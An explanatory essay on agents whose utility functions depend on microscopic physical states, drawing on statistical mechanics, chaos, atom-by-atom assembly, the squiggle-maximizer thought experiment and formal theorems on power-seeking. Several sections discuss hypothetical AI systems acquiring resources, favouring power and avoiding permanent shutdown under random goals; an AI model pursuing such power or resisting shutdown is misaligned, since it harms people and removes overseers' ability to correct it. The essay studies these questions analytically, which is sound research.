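# Agents whose goals are defined over microscopic states

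## What it means for a goal to be microscopic

In the theory of agents, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People usually describe agents' goals in terms of things of roughly human size, such as food, money, a won game or another person's health, but the theory doesn't require this. An agent with a microscopic goal might care instead about the exact arrangement of the particles in some region, or about how often some tiny pattern of atoms occurs, and be indifferent to nearly everything that people have words for. The terms for defining such goals precisely come from the physics of gases.

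### A box of gas

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A microstate is a complete description of the gas at one instant, listing the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of every molecule. That takes six numbers per molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in all, even ignoring how the molecules spin and vibrate. For most purposes, a few large-scale quantities are enough, such as pressure and temperature. A vast number of microstates have the same pressure and temperature, and a set of microstates that share the values of a few such quantities is called a macrostate.

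If a box holds four particles, numbered 1 to 4, and the only fact about each particle is whether it is in the left or right half, there are 2⁴ = 16 microstates. Grouping these by the number of particles on the left gives five macrostates, which contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 microstates. A rule that groups microstates into macrostates is called a coarse-graining. In the simplest case it is a partition, meaning that every microstate falls into exactly one group. Another coarse-graining groups the microstates by which half particle 3 is in, which gives two groups of eight. Neither coarse-graining is a finer version of the other, because particle 3 may or may not be one of two particles on the left, and when it is on the left, the total there can be anything from one to four.

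Real gases also allow many groupings of microstates, and in *What Is a Macrostate?* Shalizi and Moore describe how these groupings relate. Some are equivalent. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume yields the same macrostates as measuring temperature and entropy. Others range from coarse to fine, so "microscopic" is a matter of degree. Bulk averages give the coarsest description, local densities (which are needed to describe flow) give a much finer one, and counts of how many molecules occupy each small range of position and momentum are finer still.

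For Shalizi and Moore, the reason to prefer one partition to another depends partly on the observer and partly on the gas. An observer starts with the quantities it can measure and cares about. If their past values help predict their future in a way that their present values do not, the observer adds more quantities until the present macrostate gives as good a forecast as the whole history would. Pressure, volume and temperature already pass this test for an ideal gas near equilibrium.

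### Goals and world models

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Agents seldom know exactly what an action will bring about, so the standard theory has them compare expected utilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of every outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*). For example, an agent whose utility is the number of diamonds it makes might choose between two presses. One yields ten diamonds for certain, and the other yields thirty half the time and otherwise none. Their expected utilities are 10 and 15, so the agent chooses the second press.

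Some systems that look purposeful have no utility function. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of financial markets in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Even when no one can extract free money from a market, the rate at which its traders will swap Apple shares for Google shares can depend on the order of the trades that led to their current holdings. No function of the holdings alone can describe such preferences. Discussions of microscopic goals still mostly assume a utility function because it is the easiest way to write down an arbitrary goal.

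The agent also needs a world model, the internal structure it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. A world model can be tiny. Wentworth's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Phosphate groups attach to a molecule on the cell's surface when sugar arrives, and they detach at a regular rate. If the sugar concentration stays high, an adaptation mechanism returns the phosphate count to its baseline, so a raised count indicates that the concentration is rising. The bacterium then keeps swimming. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its sensor detects sugar one molecule at a time, but the count tracks a trend in concentration, which is a large-scale quantity. It is hard to settle whether this amounts to a model. Wentworth points out that biologists talk freely about the cell's information and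 goals, but their equations for the cell contain neither.

A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that make it up. Two models can describe the same street with different ontologies, one using atoms and bonds and the other using people and prices.

### Four kinds of microscopic goal

A microscopic goal is a utility function whose value depends on facts about microstates that everyday concepts do not describe. This definition covers at least four different kinds of goal.

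An agent might care where one particular particle is. In the four-particle box, its utility could be 1 when particle 3 is on the left and 0 otherwise. The other particles matter to it only because they might collide with particle 3 and move it. This goal is odd because it depends on the particle's label. Swapping particle 3 with a particle of the same type on the other side of the box changes the utility, although no gauge could detect the difference. In quantum mechanics, particles of the same type have no individual labels, so a goal of this kind presupposes a classical picture of the world.

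Other goals count instances of a small pattern. Take an agent that values carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, the arrangement found in diamond. It is indifferent to which atoms take part. Its utility also adds up over places, so the count for two rooms is the sum of the counts in each. Each instance is far too small to see, but one can estimate the total by weighing the diamond, because a gram contains about 5 × 10²² carbon atoms. The "molecular squiggles" in AI-risk discussions are another example of such a pattern.

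Some goals concern a physical quantity of the whole system, such as its entropy. In the small box, the entropy of a macrostate is proportional to the logarithm of the number of microstates in it, so it is highest when two particles are on each side (six microstates) and zero when all four are on the left (one microstate). It doesn't matter which particles are on each side. But the agent cannot compute this entropy until someone has chosen a coarse-graining, because a single microstate is a group of one and always has zero entropy. Physicists have long disagreed about what this dependence means. Shalizi and Moore reject the view that entropy measures only an observer's ignorance, which would imply that an ice cube melts when someone becomes ignorant enough of it. Regardless of that dispute, an instruction to maximize entropy is incomplete without a list of macrostates, and adding the list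 makes it a goal about large-scale conditions.

Finally, a utility function could score every microstate separately, with no pattern to the scores. For the small box, this is a table of 16 unrelated numbers. For 300 particles with two positions each, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Suppose the scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and consider 100 particles of which 50 are on the left. About 10²⁹ microstates have this count, and if the agent considers them equally likely, its expected utility is 0.5 to within roughly one part in 10¹⁵. Having 49 or 51 on the left gives practically the same figure. An agent that can set only the count therefore has almost no reason to prefer one count over another, except among macrostates that contain very few microstates. For example, only one microstate has all 100 particles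 on the left, and its score could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Arguments about microscopic goals often start with one kind of goal and draw a conclusion about another. For example, the fact that nobody can predict where a given molecule will be in an hour doesn't show that an agent with squiggle goals would have no use for the concept of pressure, because making squiggles doesn't require following any given molecule. The same mistake can also make large-scale concepts seem more useful than they are. An agent that counts diamond bonds has good reason to understand furnaces, electricity and probably people, because it needs them to make diamond. An agent with a patternless table of scores may not have the same reason, since almost any furnace setting may be as good as any other for its purposes.

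### Where the squiggles came from

The LessWrong forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* describes a hypothetical AI whose utility function values something people would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. The example illustrates how a very capable agent could destroy humanity without malice, by using up what people need to live.

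The earliest known version of the paperclip example is in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sent to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003. He referred to "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", without mentioning molecules or the paperclips' size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a paper with the same example that summer, and must have written it some time before. The published version, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), describes well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in designing a goal system, and a machine that consequently turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. The machine's goal is not microscopic, because it concerns ordinary paperclips.

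Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed in 2001 that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to value human expressions of happiness. Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions more accurate than any person, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

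Yudkowsky has since said the paperclips were molecular from the start, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message. No such message seems to have turned up. The wiki's revision history, under the title *Paperclip Maximizer*, shows that editors credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list message, and replaced the paperclips with squiggles. They also changed the moral. In the current entry, the designers give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an arbitrary one, whereas Bostrom's programmers specify the wrong goal.

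If every instance of a pattern scores one point, an agent with limited matter does best by making each instance as small as it can be and still count. The argument about risk does not depend on the instances being small, because squiggles the size of a mountain would be just as worthless to people.

### Concepts for planning and concepts in the goal

The concepts an agent uses to predict and plan can differ from the concepts its final goal is about. The rules of chess define checkmate in terms of squares, legal moves and an attack on the king, but a strong player spends most of a game thinking about weak pawns and control of the centre, which the definition does not mention. Either set of concepts can be the more microscopic one. An agent whose goal is about the number of diamond bonds might plan in terms of electricity prices, while a doctor with the everyday goal of a patient's recovery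 might plan in terms of how a drug molecule binds to a protein.

Evidence that a machine understands what a person is, perhaps better than people do, is evidence about its world model and doesn't establish whether its goal refers to persons. Hibbard's reply to Yudkowsky depends on this distinction. A superintelligence could surely tell a smiling human from a molecular picture of a smile, but that protects humans only if the designers succeed in making the accurate recognizer part of the goal, as Hibbard proposed they should. An agent whose goal counts both would keep making the molecular pictures, even though it could distinguish them perfectly well from smiling humans.

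Whether an agent with a microscopic goal would still plan with ordinary concepts depends largely on whether the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by Wentworth, is true. An abstraction here is a summary, much smaller than the thing it summarizes, that keeps the information relevant for prediction. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) says that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and that these small summaries are the objects and concepts people typically use. It also says that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, separates this convergence claim from his particular mathematical account of what the shared concepts are, and the convergence could be real even if that account failed. If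 the hypothesis is true, an agent that wants certain atoms in certain places would still reason about temperatures, tools and people. It could in principle get the right answer by simulating the atoms instead, but that would take exponentially more computation. The hypothesis implies nothing about which goals agents will have, and it is an empirical claim that could turn out false, or true only of some agents.

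### The questions that follow

How could an agent that can neither see nor move individual molecules act on a microscopic goal? If it acts through large-scale conditions, does its goal still determine which of them are worth tracking? People have disputed this for the case of a single gas particle. What information, if any, is useful for so many goals that almost any capable agent would keep it? Even then, two agents might divide the same world into different concepts, so it matters when one agent's concepts translate into the other's. Neural networks trained on tasks about atoms and molecules offer some evidence here, because researchers can examine what they represent.

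The remaining questions concern the goal itself. What happens to it if the agent discovers that the things the goal refers to do not exist, as a diamond maximizer might if its theory of atoms turned out to be wrong? Could someone write a goal that survives such a discovery? If a trained system acquired a microscopic goal that nobody intended, could people find and change it?

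## How a microscopic goal becomes a plan about large-scale conditions

An agent with a piston, a heater and a pressure gauge can put a gas into a macrostate of its choosing, but it has no say in which of that macrostate's microstates the gas occupies. If its utility depends on the microstate, the best it can do is compare averages. Let U(*m*) be the utility of microstate *m*, and let P(*m* | *M*) be the probability of *m* when the gas is in macrostate *M*. The value of *M* to the agent is the expected utility of the microstates inside it:

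V(*M*) = E[U | *M*] = Σ P(*m* | *M*) · U(*m*)

Putting this into the formula for an action's expected utility gives EU(*a*) = Σ P(*M* | *a*) · V(*M*), in which microstates no longer appear. The agent behaves as if it simply preferred some large-scale conditions to others. An observer could work out V from its choices but not U, because many utility functions have the same averages.

In the four-particle box, suppose the agent wants particle 3 on the left and can set only the number of particles there. If *n* particles are on the left, particle 3 is one of them with probability *n*/4, so V is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The agent will put as many particles on the left as it can. An agent that wanted particle 2 on the left would do the same.

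The derivation assumes that P(*m* | *M*, *a*) = P(*m* | *M*), meaning that how the agent reached a macrostate doesn't affect the probabilities of the microstates inside it. The assumption fails if the agent can open a small door beside particle 3 and let only that particle through. The formula assigns a value of 1/4 to having one particle on the left, but the agent has fully achieved its goal. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined such a being, which could see single molecules and operate a tiny door between two halves of a box.

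The assumption also fails briefly after any sudden change. When someone pulls out a partition and lets gas expand from the left half of a box into the whole box, the gas has the same energy and volume as gas that had filled the box all along, but for a moment most of its molecules are still on the left. The agent can fix the formula by using finer macrostates, such as the density in each part of the box. This fix doesn't work if the utility also depends on how the gas reached its present state.

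### Three microscopic goals in numbers

Suppose U is the patternless table of independent random scores. Each score is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. If *M* contains *W* equally likely microstates, V(*M*) is the average of *W* scores, so it has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/√(12*W*). Searching many macrostates for a high V therefore barely helps. If each macrostate were as large as the one with 50 of 100 particles on the left, the best of a million would typically exceed 1/2 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a litre of air, *W* has more than 10²³ digits, so the same search would gain far less.

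An agent gains far more from being able to prepare individual microstates. The probability that *k* independent scores all fall below *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the expected value of the highest is *k*/(*k* + 1). The agent can expect a score of 2/3 if it can choose between two particular microstates, 0.9 if it can choose among nine, and 0.99 if it can choose among 99.

The conditions "all on the left" and "all on the right" each contain a single microstate, so an agent gets this sort of control over them by setting the count. With 100 particles, an agent that can set only the count can expect about 0.71 from its best option, and in nearly three quarters of cases that option is to push every particle to one side. A goal with no pattern can therefore produce orderly behaviour. The agent doesn't value order in itself, but ordered macrostates are small, and small macrostates have more extreme averages.

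The advantage disappears if the table also covers things the agent doesn't control. If each score also depends on the exact state of the air around the box, then "all on the left" is again a macrostate with an astronomical number of microstates, and its value is practically 1/2. Fine control helps an agent with a patternless goal only if that control extends to nearly everything the goal depends on.

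The second goal is to have one particular molecule inside a target region of 1 cubic centimetre, somewhere in a 1-litre box. If the gas fills the box evenly, the chance is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If the agent uses pistons to squeeze the gas into 10 cubic centimetres around the target, the chance rises to 10%, although the agent still doesn't know where the molecule is. For an ideal gas that starts at atmospheric pressure and stays at room temperature, this compression takes about 470 joules of work and leaves the gas at 100 atmospheres. Cooling might work better, because a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and condenses to roughly 1.4 cubic centimetres of liquid. If the agent collects that liquid around the target, the chance is about 70%.

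The utility function here is defined in terms of one molecule and one place, but the agent's plan involves pistons, pressure and refrigeration. As long as the gas spreads evenly, V depends only on the gas's volume and position. Temperature and pressure matter because the agent needs them to change the volume.

The third goal, the diamond maximizer's, is to have as many four-bonded carbon atoms as possible. Graphite scores almost nothing because each of its atoms bonds to only three neighbours. Pressure and temperature determine which form of carbon is stable. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, graphite is slightly more stable than diamond, but existing diamonds last because their atoms have too little energy to rearrange. At 1,500 °C, diamond becomes the stable form above roughly 5.5 gigapascals, or about 55,000 atmospheres. Industrial presses work near these conditions, using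 molten metal to dissolve graphite so that its carbon can crystallize as diamond. The agent's best plan is therefore to use presses and furnaces rather than place atoms individually.

Microscopic detail makes very little difference to this agent. Atoms on a diamond's surface lack a neighbour or two, but they make up only about one atom in two million in a cube 1 millimetre across, and about one in two thousand in grains a thousandth of that width. So the agent should slightly prefer one large stone to the same mass of dust, which is again a preference about something large enough to see.

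These goals differ in how much of the variation in utility lies between macrostates, where the agent can exploit it, rather than within them. Statisticians write the split as Var(U) = Var(V(*M*)) + E[Var(U | *M*)]. If all 16 microstates of the four-particle box are equally likely, then for the goal about particle 3, U has a variance of 1/4 and V has a variance of 1/16, so a quarter of the variation is between macrostates. With *N* particles the share is 1/*N*, which is tiny for a litre of gas. For the goal about four-bonded carbon, with graphite and diamond as the macrostates, nearly all of the variation is between macrostates.

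The agent can still pursue its goal when the share is small, because it can create conditions that are not typical. If 10²² particles are left to themselves, close to half will be on the left at any time, and the exact count gives almost no information about where particle 3 is. An agent that wants particle 3 on the left can guarantee this by forcing all the particles to the left.

### Why agents seldom control the exact microstate

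An agent that knew a gas's microstate precisely could in principle compute how the molecules would move and nudge a few of them to get the arrangement it wanted. In practice this is hopeless, because collisions amplify small errors. Wentworth illustrates the problem with balls on a frictionless billiard table. The balls are 5.7 centimetres across and lie in a straight line with gaps of 57 centimetres, and the first one moves along the line with a tiny angular error ε. By the time it touches the second ball, it is 57ε centimetres off the line. The second ball leaves along the line joining the two centres, which are 5.7 centimetres apart, so its direction is wrong by 10ε. Each further collision multiplies the error by ten again. An initial error of a millionth of a radian, equivalent to missing by a millimetre at a distance of a kilometre, grows to a tenth of a radian after five collisions,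 and the last ball hit then misses its neighbour. Aiming a hundred times more accurately allows only two more collisions.

Molecules are much harder to predict. A molecule in room-temperature air travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions and collides about seven billion times a second. If each collision multiplies an error by roughly 200, then predicting the molecules' paths for one microsecond requires starting positions and velocities accurate to about 16,000 decimal places. Quantum mechanics rules out anything close to that precision.

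The total energy stays predictable because collisions between perfectly elastic balls transfer energy without changing the total. Someone who knows it to within 1% at the start still knows it to within 1% after a billion collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. Everything else about a distant future state becomes as uncertain as these constraints allow.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), chaotic models are still deterministic, meaning that only one history can follow a given state. They also have sensitive dependence, meaning that two nearby states that start a distance *d*₀ apart are typically about *d*₀·*e*^(λ*t*) apart after time *t*, where λ is positive. (The growth has to stop eventually if the system is confined to a limited range of positions and speeds.) If an agent can tolerate an error of *D*, it can forecast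 for a time of about ln(*D*/*d*₀)/λ, so each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

Intelligence does not remove this limit. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example. If the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a person nor a superintelligence can plan the next shot. A better player could still react faster, or aim for parts of the board where the bounces are less chaotic. An agent can also sometimes control a chaotic system for longer than it can predict it. AI Impacts puts the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, but an agent that seeded clouds and adjusted its actions every day could have some control over the weather for much longer, because each adjustment responds to errors before they become large. To control every molecule in a gas this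 way, the agent would have to measure and correct some 10²² molecules several times per nanosecond.

An agent can know a function and almost all of its input, yet know practically nothing about its output. Chaos is one instance of this. Take a function that turns a million input bits into one output bit, chosen at random by a coin flip for every possible input. An agent knows the whole function and 99.995% of the input, all but 50 bits. The unknown bits leave 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, or about 10¹⁵, and the outputs for these are independent coin flips. The fraction that are 1 will differ from 1/2 by about 2⁻²⁶. If the probability of a 1 is 1/2 + δ, with δ small, the agent has about 2δ²/ln 2 bits of information about the output, where one bit would determine it. On average this comes to 0.72 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits.

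The averaging is the same as for the patternless table of scores, with the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs corresponding to the microstates in one macrostate. Most functions with many inputs are like this, but the ones people usually care about are not. If the output were instead the total number of 1s in the input, the agent would know it to within about 4, out of roughly 500,000. If the output were the value held by the majority of the bits, the known bits would determine it 96% of the time. Counting diamond bonds is like counting 1s, so ignorance of individual atoms does little harm to an agent with that goal.

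### Where fine control survives

Errors shrink in some systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a system dissipative if its possible states narrow down over time onto a smaller set, known as an attractor. In the simplest case the attractor is a single point. An atom in a crystal roughly fits this case. It vibrates around its site, and if something pushes it slightly, its neighbours pull it back and the extra energy spreads away as heat. It may keep the same neighbours for millions of years. An agent that wants an atom to stay in a certain place should therefore avoid gases and build the atom into a solid.

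A digital memory circuit has two voltage levels that act as attractors. It pulls a slightly low or high voltage back towards the nearer level, so small disturbances don't accumulate. Larger disturbances can still flip a bit, but error correction deals with many of these. If a computer stores three copies of a bit, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of flipping between checks, a majority vote fails only when at least two copies flip, which has a chance of about three in a million. Cells also correct errors. They copy genes letter by letter and repair most of the mistakes, leaving about one wrong letter in a billion, or fewer. Microscopic facts can still have lasting large-scale effects, because one changed letter can cause a disease, and the organism's descendants may carry the change for thousands of years.

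People can also place single atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measures the small current between them. Operators use the current to make images, and they can use the tip to drag atoms or molecules to new positions. Computers were moving atoms this way without step-by-step human guidance before deep learning became popular. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) mentions the autonomous assembly of flawless nanostructures by Celotta, Stroscio and co-workers more than a decade ago, and a prototype memory that Kalff and colleagues built with many thousands of automated moves.

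Newer systems learn how to make the moves. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes one that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper. A neural network finds the molecules in an image, and an assignment algorithm matches molecules to target sites. A reinforcement-learning agent (one trained by trial and error to earn reward) adjusts the tip's voltage, current and speed. The agent learned from earlier moves made with randomly chosen settings. The system built an extended lattice that imitates graphene, and measurements confirmed that it had graphene's characteristic electronic structure.

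A machine that controls atoms on a surface may still have little control over the atoms in its own tip. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, had language models prepare tips for imaging, which is often the slowest part of the job. Nobody can see how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged while the microscope is running, or predict whether a voltage pulse will sharpen or blunt the tip. In one run, Claude Opus 5 applied two pulses of the same voltage and length. The first turned the tip into a cluster with several points, and the second sharpened it.

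The models coped by taking a new image after each action and changing their plans accordingly. In the first run without human help, an agent took about 71 minutes to make a deliberately spoiled tip sharp enough to resolve the atomic lattice. This approach worked less well when something unexpected had gone wrong. Cheng and colleagues bent one tip on purpose without telling the agent. It tried every procedure it had, then stopped and suggested that the tip had a stubborn second point. It never worked out that the tip was bent, though the measurements may not have contained enough information to show this.

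*From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* raises the possibility that AI control of the tip and error correction could extend atom-by-atom assembly to objects large enough to see. The obstacle is the number of atoms. At one atom per second, placing a gram of carbon would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. A million machines that each placed a million atoms per second would still need about 1,600 years. An agent whose goal depends on the number of diamond bonds would do far better with a high-pressure press. Atom placement suits goals that depend on the exact arrangement of a small object, if the object is a cold solid and the goal doesn't depend on the object's surroundings.

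### What theorems about random goals add

The formula *k*/(*k* + 1) gives 1/2 for one microstate and 2/3 for two. The same figures appear in work by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* studies worlds with finitely many states, in which each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. The paper defines the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect after leaving that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

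Their main results do not depend on uniform rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down and entering a room where it can settle in either of two places. If the three resting states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the highest reward is in the room in four of the six possible orders. Turner and colleagues generalize this to any decision where one branch contains a copy of everything in the other. Swapping the matching rewards then turns any reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger. So among all the versions of a reward function made by reshuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger branch as the smaller. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is best under most reward functions, at least for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward.

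The theorems assume an optimal agent in a fully observable world, but an agent with a goal about a gas can only choose between macrostates. For a patternless goal, large macrostates score almost the same, and the theorems cover how many goals favour an option but not how strongly they favour it. An agent would usually turn down a wider choice of pressures if it had to give up anything to get it. It would also struggle to work out which pressure it preferred, because it would have to add up an astronomical number of unrelated scores.

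Such an agent could benefit from finer control. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He shows that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely to choose one option over another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Setting the count in the four-particle box gives the agent five lotteries and mixtures of them. Being able to prepare any of the 16 microstates gives it all of these and many more. The extra control is worthless only if the agent's favourite microstate is "all on the left" or "all on the right", because it can already produce those by setting the count. For a patternless goal the chance of that is 2 in 16, so seven in eight such agents would give something up for the finer control.

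On the same definition, free information never reduces an agent's power, since the agent can ignore what it learns. That gives an agent with a microscopic goal a reason to want better microscopes. But Tarsney proves that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power unless one knows something about the agent's goals. For example, a press that can make diamond and a microscope that can arrange a thousand atoms each make possible some things that the other doesn't.

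The tendency to seek power can vanish altogether for goals about whole histories. Imagine a machine with a screen and two buttons, which an agent presses three times. If the first press is on the red button, the screen goes dark for good and later presses do nothing. If the first press is on the green button, each of the two later presses puts up either picture A or picture B. Now give the agent random scores, independent of each other:

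| What the scores depend on | Possibilities after red | Possibilities after green | Chance that green is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of screens and presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the agent has as many histories to choose from after breaking the machine as before, because pressing dead buttons in a different order counts as a different history. An agent with a random goal of this type has no general reason to keep the machine working, and its best sequence of presses would look meaningless.

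A patternless goal about exact microstates gives each microstate of the whole world a random score. In a deterministic world with time-reversible laws, different pasts always lead to different microstates. Pressing a disconnected button still moves a finger and stirs the air, so the final microstate contains a record of every press. Random scores for final microstates therefore amount to random scores for histories that include the agent's actions. Even with perfect knowledge, an agent with this goal would have no general reason to prefer being free to roam a city to being locked in a room, as long as it could move in as many distinguishable ways in either. It would have a general reason to avoid permanent shutdown, because an agent that has stopped acting has only one possible future.

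Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a related difficulty about what counts as an option. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour. Defending the theorem with the second answer requires assuming that the agent groups states roughly as people do. An agent with a patternless microscopic goal might not, since two ways of counting sheep could differ as much to it as any other two outcomes.

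Thorstad also objects that facts about reshuffled reward functions reveal little about a particular agent, which has only its own goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to agents that are far from optimal, but Turner has also become more sceptical. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post about the earlier theorems, calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents what reward functions do in training.

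One can argue that a diamond maximizer would seek resources without relying on these theorems. The wiki entry *instrumental convergence* observes that someone who couldn't tell whether a superintelligent agent wanted diamonds or paperclips could still guess that it would try to obtain more resources. For a goal that counts instances of a pattern, this follows from the goal itself, because every extra gram of carbon that goes through the press raises the diamond maximizer's score, even if the agent never learns where any atom is.

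## Whether the goal decides which large-scale concepts are useful

An agent that wants diamond bonds has an obvious use for the concept of pressure, because a diamond press works by pressure. An agent that cares only about the position of one gas particle may not. The AI safety researcher Martín Soto raised this case with Wentworth in a conversation he published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024). Soto suggested that people find pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and care about other patterns of that size.

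### Pressure and the single particle

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be a natural concept for an observer with the particle goal. Suppose the observer measures a gas now and wants to forecast its state later, once the molecules have mixed. If the observer knows the pressure, temperature and volume, the rest of the data add almost nothing to the forecast. The particle's later position is part of that later state, so the three numbers must also capture whatever the data reveal about the position. Wentworth allowed an exception for an observer who wants to know the tenth binary digit of the position. No data will help predict that digit better than chance, so the observer has no use for any abstraction. In a box 10 centimetres wide, this digit alternates between 0 and 1 across 1,024 strips, each about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

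Soto objected that pressure and position group the microstates in unrelated ways. The gas is symmetric between its particles, so learning the pressure gives no information about where this one is. (He set aside small effects, such as high pressure making it less likely that all the particles are near the centre.)

Both of them were right, because a summary can be complete and still be useless. In a sealed box of fixed size, the particle is on the left with probability 1/2 at any pressure. Pressure, temperature and volume leave out nothing the instruments reveal about its position, but only because the instruments reveal nothing about it. So as long as the box doesn't change, Wentworth's exception covers not just distant digits but even the first digit, which records which half of the box the particle is in.

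Wentworth then argued from measurement rather than goals that, roughly speaking, "you don't get to pick which macrostates to track". Observers can distinguish only the states that their instruments can distinguish, and their only choice is whether to discard some of that information. For a gas, instruments of limited precision provide little information beyond pressure, temperature and volume. Because of chaos, forecasting the particle's position any better would require extremely precise measurements of the molecules beforehand.

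Soto took this to mean that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since an observer with different sensors might end up with different summaries. He added that they might also depend on the goal, if a good summary only has to preserve the information relevant to one quantity. An observer that wants to track something its sensors can't reveal has no way to do so. Soto thought evolution would rarely produce such goals, because the mechanisms for pursuing them would serve no purpose. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

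An agent can also act on the gas, and so influence the tenth digit even though nobody can forecast it. The digit is 1 in the strip against the right-hand wall. If the agent liquefies a litre of air in a cubical box and collects the liquid against that wall, the layer is about 0.14 millimetres thick, and about 70% of it lies in that strip. An agent with a refrigerator therefore needs the concepts of temperature and volume, which are useless to it if it can only watch.

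Soto asked because Wentworth hopes that people will one day find the concepts inside a trained AI and use them to redirect its goal, which would be harder if a goal about molecular squiggles had already reshaped those concepts. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game where players learn the winning condition only near the end, they do best to spend the earlier turns gathering resources, information and general-purpose tools. He took this idea from his own work on a theorem about regulators. Agents with such goals learn many abstractions and can pick up others when they need them. Wentworth thinks people are like this, and expects that he could understand a squiggle concept if he paid attention to it. He also expects a dangerous AI to know the general properties of humans already, though perhaps not those of particular humans.

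Soto found this plausible. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but people built thermal cameras, and they would track an electron's position if someone's survival depended on it. He still wanted a quantitative argument that different agents would end up with much the same concepts. Wentworth's answer also leaves part of the original question open, because an agent that could learn any concept still has to choose which ones to use, and that choice may depend on its goal.

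### Reasoning that is both cheap and correct

Alfred Harwood, a fellow in an agent-foundations programme, made a similar case later that year in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024). He imagined a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white, and a program that moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each black pixel in the central 4 × 4 square and each white pixel on the rim. Both systems see the whole board, but their programs must be too short to include a separate instruction for every pixel.

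Harwood expects A to develop the concept of a top half and B the concept of a middle square. Neither concept would help the other system. Eight of the 18 pixels in each half of the board are in the middle square, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is in the square. Harwood concludes that when systems do share concepts, they do so almost entirely because of similarities between the systems, not because of the world.

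Wentworth replied in the comments that, to converge, systems need to share an environment, but not sensors or utility functions. If capable systems with different utility functions failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of his hypothesis. He added that the goals and constraints must encourage fairly general abilities, and the systems must actually acquire them. He also claimed that any environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker agents use different subsets of it, but should not use concepts that shade continuously into one another.

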